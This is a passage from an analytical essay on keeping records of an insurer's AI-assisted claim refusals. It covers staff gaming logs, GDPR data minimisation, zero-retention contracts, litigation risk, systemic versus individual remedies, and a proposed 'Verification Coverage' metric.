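The insurer can limit the harm by restricting who uses the log. US rules stop the aviation regulator from using cockpit recordings to penalise crews. The insurer could similarly let complaints handlers and auditors read the approval log but forbid managers to rank officers by speed. Chappidi and colleagues suggest such policies. Officers would still know that software logs which files they open, and the insurer cannot avoid this if it wants evidence of their reviews. It does not need to store everything staff type into the drafting tool, because daily counts are enough there.

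People who know what a log measures may also change their behaviour to suit it. In the survey, 23 respondents said that employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. One described colleagues who changed information in bulk to meet their performance targets and changed it back after the audit. Chappidi and colleagues also discuss "coffee badging", in which staff required to work at the office tap their entry card and leave soon afterwards. Amazon responded by counting only visits of at least two hours. If the insurer judged its officers by how long they kept a file open, some would leave files open without reading them.

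The survey collected individual accounts, so it cannot show how common such manipulation is, but one account is reason enough for an insurer to plan for it. The software should keep the old value whenever someone changes an entry, so that a bulk change made before an audit is still visible after someone reverses it. The second log also helps, because an officer who changes entries in the claims software cannot also change the document store's list of opened files. The insurer should avoid turning either log into a performance target.

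### Data minimisation and zero retention

*EU-Agent-Bench* (2025), a test of whether AI agents break EU law, reprints the GDPR's requirement that personal data be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for its purpose. The GDPR also limits how long an organisation may keep data that identifies people. But as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains, it requires organisations to be able to show that they comply, which is hard to do without records.

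These duties conflict less than they seem to, because what is necessary depends on the purpose. If the insurer keeps the papers to answer complaints, it needs them for as long as customers can complain, and should then delete them unless another duty applies. Keeping the same papers indefinitely in case they proved useful would be harder to justify. For this reason, Chappidi and colleagues warn against recording widely at first and cutting back later.

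Solozobov recommends storing a hash in place of personal details. A hash can confirm that two files are identical, but it cannot show what was in them. If the faulty update had cut page 12 from the papers, the model's copy would have a different hash from the customer's copy, but so would a complete copy that someone had rescanned. The insurer needs the text itself to answer her complaint.

Deleting data for privacy can also make unfairness harder to detect. Chappidi and colleagues cite a British police force whose face recognition system deleted the images of people it did not recognise, which hindered later tests of whether the system was fair.

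Some AI services offer zero-retention contracts, under which the provider deletes each request and output after answering. *Responsible AI in Business* (2026) calls the type of contract decisive for data protection risks and says that business contracts should include rules on retention and deletion. Zero retention is sensible protection against a leak at the provider. The insurer can still keep its own copy, but it must obtain the exact input and output before the provider deletes them. Because it can't check its copy against the provider's, it also needs another independent record, such as a log from a gateway that its IT department runs between the claims software and the model.

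### Records that attract lawsuits

A company's lawyers may object that detailed records give claimants evidence to use in court. Brandes concedes that decision records expose the organisation that writes them, and one respondent in Chappidi and colleagues' study feared that leaked records would help competitors.

The objection is correct but incomplete. In the earlier example, 480 of the 1,256 disputed refusals were wrong, and good records would help those customers win. But the insurer owes them the money, so this is a weak reason to keep no records. The same records would help it defend the other 776 refusals, which it may struggle to do with only a policy and an audit report. A court may also hold missing evidence against a company that should have kept it. The insurer can reasonably limit its exposure by deleting records on a fixed schedule, as long as it stops deleting them when a complaint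 arrives.

### Governing the system or remedying the case

Some scholars think that attention to single cases is misplaced. Douek (2022), in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, argues that online platforms make too many decisions for individual appeals to hold them to account. In November 2026, the EU's public database of platforms' moderation decisions, which Brandes sampled, listed more than 4.7 billion. Douek says that giving users more and more rights of review produces "accountability theatre", and that platforms make the most important choices earlier, when they design their rules and systems. In Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, a review of Douek's article adds that a moderator can restore one post without fixing the faults in training and design. Gillis and Simons make a related argument about the GDPR, that organisations should justify their systems publicly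 instead of giving technical explanations to isolated individuals.

The insurer's figures support part of this view. If the insurer wrongly refuses 1,200 claims and 480 of those customers complain, even a perfect complaints process leaves 720 people without their money. Halving the model's error rate would prevent 600 of the wrong refusals, whether or not those customers would have complained. The people who don't complain may also have the least time, money or confidence.

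Douek's argument from scale is weaker here, though. The insurer receives about five disputes a working day, which a small team can investigate properly.

In *Binary Governance*, Kaminski (2019) argues that regulating algorithms requires both system-wide measures and individual rights because it serves different purposes. One is instrumental, to prevent errors and bias, and system-wide measures such as audits can do much of this. Another is to protect dignity, since a person may object to being treated as a member of a category. A third is justification, which requires decisions to rest on legitimate reasons. Kaminski argues that only individual rights can fully address the concerns about dignity and justification. The insurer's customer cannot learn from a lower error rate why her claim was refused.

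Kaminski also thinks that individual rights can improve the governance of whole systems. The GDPR leaves much of the detail to regulators and companies, with little public scrutiny, so people who use their own rights may reveal what outsiders would otherwise miss. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) therefore proposes a right to contest AI decisions in addition to system-wide rules. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* similarly argues that one challenge to a government decision can uncover errors that affect many people, and can save money in the long run.

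With the faulty update, for example, one complaint about the missing page 12 could lead the insurer to everyone else affected. Without a record of what the model received, the insurer might pay that one claim and never discover the fault. The case for doing both is therefore the strongest, and records of single uses serve both purposes.

### Verification Coverage

Buyers and regulators may want to judge, without reading thousands of records, how well an organisation checks its AI. In *The Open-Box Fallacy*, Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) propose a measure called Verification Coverage, to appear beside capability scores in model cards and regulatory disclosures. They argue that society should authorise AI much as it licenses surgeons. For surgeons, it relies on exams, monitoring, liability and the power to withdraw a licence, without understanding how their brains work.

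The measure has six components, and each deployment gets 1 or 0 for each. The last column below imagines the insurer's evidence.

| Component | Proposed evidence | The insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Domain coverage | Share of requests inside the declared scope | 95% of claims are of a type it tested |
| Verifier strength | Whether each output has a check, and how good the checkers are | 98% of refusals have a recorded review |
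| Monitoring maturity | A statistically valid plan to detect failures after launch | It re-examines 400 refusals a year |
| Accountability clarity | A named responsible party | The head of claims |
| Contestability | A route of appeal, with response times and results | A complaints team that publishes both |
| Revocation readiness | Set triggers for restricting or stopping the system, and someone to act on them | None |

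The lowest component decides the result:

*Verification Coverage = min(1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0) = 0*

The insurer would therefore not get authorisation until it had decided when to switch the model off. This rule stops a company from making up for a missing safeguard with a high score elsewhere. Konrad and colleagues also want organisations to publish all six results, which would show the insurer what to fix.

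The measure is less informative about single uses. Only domain coverage and verifier strength draw on individual requests or outputs. Konrad and colleagues also do not specify what share of cases must be reviewed to earn a 1, so a system might earn it when 98% of refusals have a recorded review and the other 800 a year do not. The measure could also count a careless click as a check.

The rule may also be too strict to apply immediately. Konrad and colleagues rated the existing regimes for AI in medicine, credit, employment, autonomous systems and criminal justice as high, medium or low on each component. Every regime was low on at least one, so all five would fail if "low" counted as 0. Medicine was low on monitoring, partly because a review of 692 AI medical devices approved in the United States found that only 62 had documents containing a forward-looking study of performance after release.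 Konrad and colleagues present the ratings as an illustration and say the measure is not a validated score. An individual hospital could also do more than the regime requires.

A figure based on actual disputes would be more useful to customers. The insurer could publish the share of complaints for which it could establish what the model received and whether a person reviewed the output. If it could do this for 1,130 of 1,256 complaints, the share would be 90%. It would have to define "reviewed" beforehand. It would also have to count every complaint with missing evidence as a failure, because otherwise it could improve the figure by leaving those complaints out.
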